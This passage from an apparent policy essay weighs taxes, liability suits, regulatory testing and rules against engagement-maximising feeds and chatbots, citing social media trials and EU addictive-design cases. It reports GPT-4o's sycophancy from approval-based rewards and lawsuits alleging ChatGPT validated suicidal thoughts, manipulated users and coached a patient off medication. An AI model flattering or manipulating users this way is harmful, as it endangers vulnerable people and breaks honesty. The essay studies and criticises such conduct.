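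Small changes in the definition matter too. Faivre and Cen consider a tax credit for AI companies that pay the writers and artists whose work they train on. A company will sign a few large licensing deals if the credit depends on the total amount it pays, but will make many small payments if the credit depends on how many people it pays.

Several economists have proposed taxing digital advertising, which is why many companies want users' time. In 2019, Paul Romer called for a tax on revenue from targeted digital advertising, with higher rates for larger companies, partly to push them towards subscriptions. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson later proposed a flat 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. Maryland enacted a tax of up to 10% in 2021. Some countries have taxed digital companies' revenue more broadly, though a few have withdrawn those taxes under trade pressure.

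The four companies described earlier each spent $3 million on tuning to gain $10 million in advertising revenue. A tax on their profits would not stop them, because they would keep part of the $7 million difference at any rate below 100%. A tax on revenue is more effective because it ignores the $3 million cost and takes a share of the full $10 million. But tuning would remain profitable until the rate reached 70%, when each company would keep only the $3 million it had spent. Real companies can adjust how much they tune their feeds, so a lower rate would probably have some effect, but the rates that governments have tried are modest compared with 70%.

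An advertising tax also treats a minute of lost sleep the same as a minute of a good film. Its most useful effect might be the one Romer wanted, a shift to subscriptions, because a company that charges a monthly fee earns nothing directly from an extra hour of use. But a company that wants subscribers to renew can still optimise for approval or habit. The tax would not have affected the reward for thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

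A company that owes a tax may pass it on by raising its prices. Faivre and Cen point out that corrective taxes often work this way, because people then buy less of the harmful product. A free feed has no price to raise. The company might charge advertisers more, and they might charge shoppers more, but users would have no new reason to spend less time on the feed, so the tax can only work by changing how the company designs it. With a paid chatbot, a higher price could reduce use directly, although it would deter people who benefit from the chatbot as well as those it harms.

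Companies can also avoid a tax by moving the taxed activity. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead AI companies to seek out the lowest rates, including abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have the same worry about an automation tax in a single country, and suggest international coordination or a border charge like those in carbon policy. A tax on advertising shown to a country's residents is harder to escape this way because the users stay where they are.

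### When the developer and the regulator disagree

Even if officials could measure a harm afterwards, they would have to act before anyone knew how large it would be. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study what happens when the developer of a new algorithm is more optimistic about its risks than the regulator, and the regulator cannot tell how optimistic the developer is.

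Suppose a new ranking model is worth $40 million to its users and the developer can collect all of this in fees. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model will do $500 million of harm to other people, while the developer thinks the chance is 2%. If the government charges a tax equal to whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay $10 million and releases the model. By the regulator's estimate, the expected harm is $100 million, so the release makes society $60 million worse off on average.

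In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) prove the general result that a tax on realised harm leads to the best outcome if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. If the developer is too optimistic, it releases too much despite the tax. The tax also fails if the developer can never owe more than it has earned, because the developer then ignores the worst cases.

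The government could instead tax the harm it expects. An upfront charge of $100 million would stop the release in the example whatever the developer believed. But the tax is harder to set for testing. In the model, the developer can first release the algorithm to a limited number of users, learn something about the harm and then decide whether to release it to everybody. An optimistic developer expects good news, so it overvalues the test and exposes more people than the regulator would. To correct this, the tax on test users must be higher for more optimistic developers. But developers who know this will pretend to be pessimistic. A single rate would leave some developers testing on too many people and others on too few.

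Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control how many people use the algorithm instead. It first decides whether the developer may release the algorithm to everyone or only to a limited number of test users. After a test, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each one tests on as many people as the limit allows, and the regulator doesn't need to know what each developer believes. The same policy works when users overlook harm to themselves.

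The idea has precedents. In 2015, Britain's financial regulator began letting firms test new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 other regulators have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as evidence that developers will sometimes hold back a product to learn about its risks.

The case against taxes is narrower than it may sound. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could reproduce their policy by confiscating a developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the limit, though such a tax would effectively be a rule. They also judge outcomes by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the regulator is too pessimistic, its policy will keep good products off the market, and this won't count as a mistake in the model. In a still earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles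 (2023) let developers choose how innovative to make their algorithms, and found that testing and approval no longer guaranteed an efficient result.

For proxy harms, the main doubt is whether a test would reveal anything. OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o did not expose the problem. A trial of a few weeks can't detect sleep that gets worse over years, and a trial on a few thousand scattered students can't show how it feels to be the only one in a class without an account. The model allows for harms that only a release to the whole population is sure to reveal, but in such cases the regulator may learn nothing from a small test and have no more information for the second decision than for the first.

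Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, agree that ordinary corrective taxes work badly when people disagree, but they propose a different kind of payment. Each firm pays or receives

(*a* − *A*) × *p*

where *a* is what the firm does, *A* is the average across all firms, and *p* is a price that depends on an outcome everyone can observe afterwards. Applied to feeds, *a* might be session length and the outcome might be a national measure of sleep. If the average session is 60 minutes, a company's is 70, and poor sleep figures set the price at $1 million a minute, the company pays $10 million, which goes to companies with sessions below the average. A company with private reasons to expect poor figures would shorten its sessions in advance. Since the payments cancel out, the industry as a whole pays nothing, which might make the scheme easier to pass.

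In their model, this does better than a corrective tax based on public information. One of their applications is an AI arms race in which firms invest too much. But every firm in the model is too small to affect the average, which would not be true of four large companies. The scheme also needs an outcome that tracks the harm, and national sleep figures might worsen for other reasons, such as a heatwave.

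The two proposals reflect different views of why developers and regulators disagree. Andrei and Garlappi assume that firms know things the regulator does not, so policy should encourage them to act on what they know. Guerreiro and colleagues treat the developer's optimism as something to overrule. A cap throws away useful information if a company is optimistic because it has run experiments that the regulator hasn't seen. But the company's opinion deserves less weight if its optimism comes from the profit it expects to make, and outsiders can't easily tell which is the case.

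### Rights and revenue

Faivre and Cen think some harms, particularly loss of privacy and discrimination, may be poor candidates for a tax. A tax lets a company carry on as long as it pays. That is reasonable for an hour of scrolling, which someone enjoys and which harms others a little. But most people would not want an employer to be able to buy permission to reject applicants because of their race, even at a price that reflected the harm.

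For other harms, a tax may be worth having even if it changes nobody's behaviour, because it raises money. Faivre and Cen suggest spending some of the money on people harmed by AI and some on oversight. For 2026, the US government gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards, at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for its centre for AI standards. A 0.1% tax on $100 billion of revenue would raise $100 million, nearly twice that $55 million.

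A tax to fund oversight avoids much of the measurement problem, since its rate does not have to match the harm. It can also rely on the tax auditors and accountants that governments and companies already have. In the United States, Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, while most other legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Fees on tobacco manufacturers, which help pay for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, are a precedent. But unless the law reserves the money for oversight, a later government can spend it on something else.

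Correcting a harm can conflict with raising money from it, because a corrective tax that works reduces its own revenue. An agency funded by a tax on minutes of use would lose part of its budget whenever people spent less time on their phones. A low tax on all of the companies' revenue would tie the budget less closely to the harm. Some of the money could pay for long-term studies of how feeds and chatbots affect sleep, attention and trust. A government would need those studies before it could set a corrective rate.

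## Making firms pay damages

A government that doesn't know the right tax rate can let people sue for damages instead. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has the same reason to prevent that harm as one that pays a correct tax, and nobody has to calculate the harm until it has happened.

How well this works depends on the rule that courts apply. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) compares the two. Suppose a chatbot company does $100 million of harm a year with no safeguards, $60 million if it spends $10 million on them, and $50 million if it spends $30 million. Harm and spending together come to $100 million, $70 million and $80 million, so the company should spend $10 million.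 Under strict liability it will choose to, because it pays the whole total. The court has to observe only the harm, not which safeguards exist or what they cost.

A negligence rule is harder for the court to apply, because it has to work out that $10 million is the right amount to spend and then find out what the company spent. A company that meets the standard owes nothing for the remaining $60 million of harm, so it has no reason to limit how much people use the product. The standard also can't cover anything the court can't observe, such as the weight a ranking model gives to session length. Courts nevertheless use negligence for most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

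Users can also sue over harm to themselves, such as lost sleep, although such harm is not an external cost. Shavell finds that liability adds little when customers can judge each company's risks, because they will pay less for a dangerous product. Liability matters much more when customers underestimate the danger.

### Shavell's conditions

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety regulations control a risk better: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether the companies could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

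Liability works well for risks that companies understand better than officials do, because it leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies. Feeds seem to fit this description, since a platform can run experiments on millions of users. At a trial in August 2026, a former Meta employee testified that internal studies had found young users exposed to harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta acknowledged publicly, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). But a company has no such data on people who never open its app. Internal studies can also become evidence against the company, which gives it a reason not to run them. And an over-optimistic developer will underestimate the damages it will have to pay, just as it would underestimate a tax on realised harm.

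A company's ability to pay matters because it can't lose more than it has. If a start-up with $50 million in assets could do $1 billion of harm, the threat of damages will make it about as careful as if the harm were $50 million. Meta, which made a profit of around $16 billion in one quarter of 2026, can pay most claims. A small chatbot company may not be able to, especially if the harm takes fifteen years to appear, because the company may no longer exist by then.

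The cost of administering lawsuits is a reason not to rely on them when each loss is small. Shavell points out that a victim will spend up to a dollar to prove that her loss was a dollar greater, and the company will spend as much to prove that it was a dollar smaller. Most people with small losses will not sue.

### Twenty dollars each

Suppose a feed costs each of 10 million people $20 in lost sleep, so that the total harm is $200 million. If the chance that any one person claims and proves her loss is 5%, the company expects to pay

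10,000,000 × $20 × 0.05 = $10 million

The firm would therefore refuse to spend $50 million on a redesign that removed all the harm, although society would be $150 million better off. The 5% figure is a high estimate, because few people would hire a lawyer over $20, and fewer still could prove that the feed, rather than coffee or a crying baby, kept them awake.

A class action spreads the legal costs across everyone with the same complaint by combining their claims in one suit. Nobody would spend $5 million on expert witnesses to recover $20, but it may be worth spending that much to recover $200 million. If the class had a 50% chance of winning, the company would expect to pay $100 million and would choose the redesign. But the class has to prove something that is true of all its members. This is easier when a company has overcharged everyone by the same amount than when it has disturbed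 their sleep, because many members would have slept badly anyway.

Courts can also raise damages to make up for victims who never claim. Shavell shows that if a company has to pay for its harm only with probability *q*, multiplying the damages by 1/*q* restores the right incentive. Here *q* is 5%, so each successful claimant would receive 20 × $20 = $400, and 500,000 of them would receive $200 million in total. But more people will bother to claim $400 than $20. If the larger sum raised *q* to 10%, the company would pay $400 million, twice the harm, and would have reason to be too cautious. So the court has to predict how many people will claim at the amount it sets.

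The US Constitution also limits punitive damages, which are damages above the plaintiff's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, though it left some room for small or hard-to-detect losses. In the example, they would be 19 times the compensation. The multiplier is also meant to make a firm pay for harm to everyone who didn't sue, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not parties to the case.

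Neither remedy helps if nobody can tell what caused a particular loss. Courts traditionally hold a company liable only if it is more than 50% likely to have been the cause. Suppose 6 people in 100 would sleep badly anyway and a feed adds another 2. For any of the eight, the chance that the feed caused the bad sleep is 25%, so the company pays nobody. Under proportional liability, it would pay each of the eight a quarter of their loss. These payments add up to two full losses, which is the harm the company did.

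When several companies sell similar products, courts can use market shares to estimate how likely each one is to have caused the harm. Shavell notes that this is flawed because one company's product may be safer than another's. Four companies of equal size that each do $50 million of harm would split a $200 million bill equally. If one of them makes its feed harmless, the bill falls to $150 million and its own share to $37.5 million. It has prevented $50 million of harm but saves only $12.5 million, and its competitors save the rest.

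Sometimes the causes can't be separated even in principle. A student might stay awake only because three apps take turns sending her notifications. If the three companies act independently and split the damages, each pays too little to have the right incentive. A negligence rule works better because a company that alone falls short of the standard has to pay all the damages, but the court then needs to know the right standard.

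### Damages for disasters that nobody could pay for

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil applies the idea of scaled-up damages to AI catastrophes. Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too great for any company or insurer to pay for, or would leave no working courts to award damages. The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent such a disaster. Weil therefore wants courts to add the expected cost of uninsurable harms to the damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

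For example, suppose an AI system has a weakness with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but a company with only $10 billion to lose would expect to lose just $100,000. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident that does $10 million of damage. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the minor accident occurs, the company expects to pay an extra $100 million and takes the catastrophe fully into account.

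Weil would allow these punitive damages even if nobody at the company had been malicious or reckless, and would require AI companies to carry liability insurance so they could pay. Companies don't usually want enough insurance to cover harms they could never pay for. As Shavell explains, someone with $10,000 who buys cover for a $100,000 liability is mostly paying to insure $90,000 he would never have lost.

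Weil's proposal faces several objections. A court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the punitive damages ten times too high. A regulator setting safety standards would face much the same uncertainty. If a system fails catastrophically without first causing a minor accident of the same kind, nobody will have paid damages in advance. Finally, punitive damages of $1 billion for a $10 million accident would be a hundred times the compensation, far above the Supreme Court's usual limit.

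Shavell finds that compulsory insurance works well if insurers can observe a company's precautions and charge careful companies less. If they can't, full insurance makes companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. An insurer can check whether a warehouse has sprinklers, but it may struggle to judge how safely a company trained its model.

A similar approach could apply to slow harms that are spread over many people rather than concentrated in one disaster. For example, a teenager who became seriously ill could receive extra damages on behalf of everyone who was slightly worse off. The ruling in *Philip Morris v. Williams* makes that difficult in the United States.

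### The social media cases

Thousands of Americans have sued social media companies, claiming that the companies designed their apps to be addictive and so harmed children. The courts are trying a few of these suits first as test cases. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) and later reports give the following sequence:

| Date | Who sued | Result |
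|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman | A jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube |
| March 2026 | New Mexico | A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million; the combined penalty later reached $942 million |
| August 2026 | R.K.C., another individual | Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled; R.K.C. withdrew the claims against Meta |
| August 2026 | 52 attorneys general of states and territories | Meta settled for up to $17.1 billion |
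| November 2026 | S.J. and K.D.B., aged 16 and 18 | The last of the four companies settled before the trial |

In K.G.M.'s case, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed and run their platforms and had failed to warn users of the risks. CBS News's *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reported that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. K.G.M. had used YouTube from age 6 and Instagram from age 9, and blamed them for contributing to depression and suicidal thoughts.

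Meta argued that the plaintiff's problems came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said that she had watched its short videos for an average of one minute a day. But her lawyers only had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not the main cause, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. The judge told jurors to consider only design features, such as autoplay and endless feeds. They had to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw, because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post.

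The substantial-factor test makes it easier for plaintiffs to win when several causes combine, but proving the harm still takes a long time. The trial lasted more than a month, and the jurors then deliberated for nine days over the history of one woman with a serious illness. No court could do that for 10 million people who each lost $20 worth of sleep. The punitive damages only doubled the compensation, which would make up for the harm companies escape paying for only if they otherwise paid for half of all the harm they did.

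The verdict may not last. The trial judge refused to overturn it (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), but both companies appealed in July 2026 (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), and no appeals court appears to have ruled as of early November. The companies have meanwhile avoided another verdict by settling. Snap was the last to settle with S.J. and K.D.B. (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, 2026). The next test trials are due in March 2027 (Cybernews, *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat’s addictive features*).

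The amounts are large enough to matter. In *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, Morris cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that other settlements have ranged from $2 million to $2.5 million and that about 9,800 cases are pending, including some 2,000 from school districts. At $2 million each, those cases would cost nearly $20 billion. The total could be much lower, because weaker claims usually settle for less, or much higher if school districts win large sums.

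Meta's settlement with the states shows more clearly how lawsuits can change a product. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restrictions. They will be able to choose a non-personalised feed, and an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. Meta denied wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that critics noted the settlement does not address endless scrolling and that the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding.

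The payments themselves give Meta little new reason to shorten sessions. Even the maximum payments, spread over ten years, would take less than 3% of its profits if it kept earning about $16 billion a quarter. They also don't rise when teenagers spend another hour on Instagram. The new restrictions and the threat of further lawsuits are more likely to affect what Meta does next.

Meta has to pay about $5 billion of the settlement only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. If they do, Meta would also have to cut the default limit from two hours to one. Meta was willing to pay more and restrict its product further as long as its rivals had to do the same. This suggests that Meta expects to lose users by acting alone, as the trap theory predicts, but it doesn't show that Meta would have adopted the limits without a lawsuit if it had no rivals.

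### The chatbot cases

Lawsuits over chatbots are at an earlier stage. Lawyers filed three against OpenAI in October 2026, with claims that include product liability, negligence and wrongful death. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), one concerns a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, and alleges that OpenAI designed it to maximise engagement. The plaintiffs in the other two say that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis.

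Causation may be easier to argue with chatbots than with feeds, because a chatbot leaves a record of what it told a particular person. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, cite his conversations as evidence that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that, to the extent his death can be attributed to any cause, his own misuse of the product caused or contributed to it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes this case and another involving a man who killed his mother and himself after long use of ChatGPT. If the claim in that case is right, the mother's death is an external cost.

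Another suit concerns GPT-4o, the model in OpenAI's sycophancy episode. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, say the model helped her plan to stop taking her medication and praised her for refusing a blood test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. The allegations, like those in the other suits, are unproven.

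All of these cases involve severe harm to someone a court can identify. Successful suits may still protect people with milder problems, because a company that makes its chatbot less flattering to avoid a wrongful-death suit makes it less flattering for everybody. But the company could instead add a filter that detects users in crisis and leave the rest of the product unchanged.

### Harms that nobody can sue over

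A large organisation can sometimes recover costs that individuals can't prove. It was hard to show that cigarettes had caused a particular smoker's cancer, so American states sued tobacco companies for what they had spent on treating sick smokers. According to the essay *Regulation Works*, Mississippi sued first, in 1994, and by 1998 a total of 46 states had reached a settlement worth $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement came nearly half a century after a major British study had linked smoking to lung cancer. School districts that sue social media companies are in a similar position, since they may pay for extra counsellors without knowing which app caused which student's problems.

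Damages work only if the harm costs somebody money. The political hostility that Milli and colleagues measured on Twitter mostly doesn't. A woman whose brother-in-law has become hostile about politics has no medical bill and can't say which tweets changed him. Even if she could, Section 230 might protect the company because other people wrote the tweets.

The student left out because she is not on Instagram can say exactly what hurts her, but her loss comes from her classmates' decisions to join, which they had every right to make, and she isn't a customer to whom Instagram sold a defective product. Some products may also be so cheap and useful that people accept the damage and nobody feels wronged enough to sue.

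A small loss of trust or attention across a whole country would be even harder to bring to court. Researchers compare a product's users with non-users, but if the effects spread to non-users, no unaffected group is left to compare them with. The deadline for bringing a claim may also pass before a long study could detect the change.

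## Setting rules that bind every firm

A rule can protect people who could never win a lawsuit, because an inspector only has to show that a company broke the rule, not that it harmed a particular person. A common rule, which limits every competitor at once, also removes a company's fear of losing users to a rival that carries on as before. But officials have to decide what to limit and by how much, and sometimes a tax would work better.

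### When a limit is better than a tax

If officials know what it would cost a company and its users to cut back, a tax and a limit can achieve the same thing. In the earlier example, one more hour on a feed was worth 40 − *h* cents to a user and the company together, so either a 10-cent tax or a limit of 30 hours a month would stop her at 30 hours. The choice matters when officials are unsure of these costs. Pizer explains in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997) that a tax fixes the marginal cost of complying and leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, while a limit does the reverse. Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which kind of uncertainty does less damage.

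Suppose officials know only that another hour is worth either 37 − *h* or 43 − *h* cents, with equal probability. Under a 10-cent tax, the user stops at 27 hours in the first case and 33 in the second. Under a 30-hour limit, she stops at 30 in both. Which of these is closer to the best outcome depends on how quickly the harm to other people rises:

| Harm to others from one more hour | Best number of hours | Loss with the tax | Loss with the limit |
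|---|---|---|---|
| Rises slowly: *h*/3 cents | 27.75 or 32.25 | 0.4 cents | 3.4 cents |
| Rises steeply: nothing below about 27 hours, then 3*h* − 80 cents | 29.25 or 30.75 | 10.1 cents | 1.1 cents |

The losses are per user per month, compared with the best outcome. When harm rises slowly, people who get more out of the feed should use it more, and the tax lets them. When harm rises steeply, even a few hours too many do a lot of damage, and only the limit prevents them.

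Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a tax over a limit is

σ²(*c* − *d*) / 2*c*²

Here *c* is how much the cost of giving up another hour rises with each hour given up, *d* is how much the harm from another hour rises with each hour of use, and σ² is the variance of the officials' error about the cost. In the example, *c* is 1 and σ² is 9, so the tax is 3 cents better when *d* is 1/3 and 9 cents worse when *d* is 3.

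Bourany (2023) points out in *Price vs Quantity* that uncertainty about the harm itself does not appear in the formula. A wrong estimate of the harm makes a tax and a limit worse by the same amount, at least if that error is unrelated to the error about costs. So although nobody knows how much sleep a feed takes from other people, that alone is not a reason to prefer a limit.

Not knowing the costs of compliance can be a reason to prefer a limit to a tax. Most economists prefer carbon taxes to emissions permits, a preference that Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, traces to Weitzman's result. But Weitzman assumed that officials could at least put probabilities on the costs. Hill finds that when officials are severely uncertain about how steeply costs rise, the best permit scheme is more efficient than the best tax. Officials may well be in this position with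 feeds, since nobody outside the companies knows how much revenue they would lose by ranking posts differently. Harm that builds up is another reason to prefer a limit. Karp and Hoel (2001) report that several studies of accumulating pollutants favour quotas more strongly when the pollutant decays slowly. A loss of trust that took years to repair would resemble such a pollutant.

The harm from lost sleep probably rises steeply at some point. Half an hour of scrolling at 8 p.m. does most teenagers little harm, but the same half hour at 2 a.m. on a school night does much more, so a limit on night use is easier to justify than a limit on total hours. Nobody has measured how the harm from political hostility rises with use, so officials can't use Weitzman's comparison to choose a remedy for it.

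### What an inspector can see

Real rules seldom limit the harm directly. Apart from the testing before release that Guerreiro and colleagues favour, a government has five main options:

| Rule | What the regulator must observe | How a company can comply without reducing the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a design feature | Whether the product contains the feature | Replace it with something that holds users just as long |
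| Minimum age | How old users are | Close the accounts it detects, while children return with a false age or watch without an account |
| Duty to assess and reduce risk | How people use the product, and how they would use a safer version | Leave awkward figures out of the assessment and offer tools that users ignore |
| Audit | Whether the auditor is independent and can inspect the systems that matter | Document every procedure and keep the same goal for the ranking model |
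| Access to data for researchers | Whether the data are complete and arrive in time | Hand over public posts but not the results of internal experiments |

The first two restrict what a company may sell and to whom. Audits and access to data instead give a regulator the evidence it needs to enforce the other rules. Without that evidence, the regulator has to take the company's word for how users behave.

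A ban is the easiest kind of rule to check, but also among the easiest to get round. If a law forbids endless scrolling, a company can show twenty videos at a time with a large button for the next twenty. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, argues that addictive design is a property of the whole service. Endless scrolling removes the natural stopping points, notifications bring users back, and an algorithm learns from their data what will hold their attention. Users can't tell when the next rewarding video will come, so they keep watching, much as they would keep playing a slot machine. Removing one of these features may therefore achieve little if the company still optimises for time spent.

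### Europe's cases against addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, imposes a duty to assess and reduce risk. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed at both (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had disregarded how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also said that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required extra time and skill from parents. The Commission suggested phasing out endless scrolling, adding effective breaks, including at night, and changing the recommendation algorithm.

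TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar* cites a Commission spokesman who said that 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU used TikTok more than any other platform after midnight, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it. A regulator can collect such figures, but they measure use rather than harm. They also don't show how many of these teenagers would have stayed up watching something else without TikTok.

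The Commission reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook in July, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). Meta could point to time-management tools that it had already switched on by default for teenagers, but teenagers could easily dismiss them, and the Commission found that they did not meaningfully reduce use. The restrictions in Meta's later settlement with American states may work better because only a parent can lift them.

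In November, the Commission turned from individual features to TikTok's algorithm. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed can trap users in "rabbit holes" by showing more and more videos about sadness or body image to people who have watched a few. The Commission suggested changes such as giving more weight to users' explicit preferences and no longer using viewing time to choose videos, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). A senior EU official acknowledged that the target was TikTok's engagement-based business model.

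This comes close to banning the proxy. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues gives some reason to think it could help, since ranking tweets by what users said they wanted made the selection less angry. But an algorithm can often predict viewing time from likes, comments and replays, so TikTok could delete viewing time from its list of signals and still select much the same videos. To find out whether this had happened, a regulator would have to compare what users saw and how long they stayed before and after the change.

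Europe has adopted its rule, but whether platforms comply with it is still in dispute. All three findings were preliminary, and the one on Instagram and Facebook came almost 26 months after the Commission opened its case. If the Commission confirms a finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) described the legal basis of the Meta finding as contestable. At the time of Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*, only the advertising transparency part of the TikTok investigation had ended in binding commitments. A preliminary finding does not oblige a company to redesign its feed, so these cases can't yet show how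 a redesign would affect users' sleep or mental health.

In autumn 2026 the Commission also proposed two more specific laws, the KIDS Act for minors and the Digital Fairness Act for consumers generally. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), these were the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative part. The Digital Fairness Act would let users switch off features such as endless scrolling. Several members of the European Parliament objected that this leaves the burden on users, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The Social Democrats want addictive features to stay off until a user asks for them.

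An off switch helps people who know they have a problem and look for the setting. Someone who means to spend five minutes on the app and stays for two hours may never look for it. If the feature were off by default, a company would have to persuade each user to turn it on, and would no doubt try to do so with frequent, attractive requests.

The proposal tries to anticipate such tricks. Its Article 29 would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). A regulator could then challenge the twenty-video button without waiting for a new law, but it would have to show that the button defeats the purpose of the old one. The Act is still only a proposal (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).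 The Parliament and the member states can change it, and governments have delayed or repealed other technology laws after passing them.

### Age limits and companion chatbots

Australia introduced a more direct limit in December 2025, when it began requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from holding accounts. The following month, the government announced that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that the companies acted on a large scale, but not how many children stopped using social media. One child may have had several accounts or opened a new one with a false age, and the law does not stop children from watching videos without logging in.

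Evasion matters more than usual here because the college students in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues minded being left out of TikTok far more than losing it together. If younger teenagers feel the same way, a girl who obeys the ban while most of her classmates evade it may be worse off than before the ban. A ban that removes half the users could then achieve much less than half the benefit.

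This also makes the effect hard to measure. Researchers could compare Australians just under 16 with those just over 16, which would show how having an account affects an individual teenager. But that comparison would miss the benefit of having classmates who aren't on the app either. Measuring that benefit would require comparing whole schools or countries, which differ in many other ways. The EU may provide another case, since the Commission plans to ban social media for children under 13 and allow only limited, supervised access until 15.

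China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, address chatbots that act as companions. A December 2025 draft from the country's internet regulator would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to intervene when a user showed signs of dependence. An inspector can easily check whether the reminder appears, but a user can easily dismiss it, as teenagers do on Instagram. Dependence is much closer to the actual harm, but to detect it a provider has to model how attached each user is, and it could use the same model to keep users attached.

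The rules are too recent for anyone to know whether they make people less dependent over several years. Europe may adopt similar rules, since the Digital Fairness Act would also cover chatbots and AI companions whose design encourages excessive use, according to Monitorul de Galati's *UE pregătește reguli drastice pentru platformele online*.

### Why firms may want a rule they would not follow alone

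In the first version of the four-company example, the race to tune feeds left each company $1 million worse off than if nobody had tuned. A company that stopped on its own would save the $3 million cost but lose $10 million in advertising, leaving it $8 million worse off than if nobody had tuned. Every company would therefore vote for a ban that covered all four, but none would stop tuning on its own. The conditional terms in Meta's settlement with the American states fit this pattern.

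Companies' support for a rule doesn't prove that they are in such a race, though. A large platform may welcome a rule requiring an expensive age-checking system because a small competitor can't afford one.

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models may be racing each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three such labs during a hypothetical takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Finishing sooner improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also leaves less time for safety research and so raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three businesses. The model's numbers are an illustrative calibration for catastrophic risk,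 not estimates of what real labs will do, and they have no bearing on how much harm feeds cause.

Gan asks how much safer a month of delay must make the takeoff before a lab will accept it. If the three labs decided together, they would accept a month that reduced the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly rate, *r*, at which they discount later profits. (For small risks, the cumulative hazard is roughly the probability of a catastrophe.) A lab that decides alone demands a reduction of

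*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 0.75 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3 percentage points

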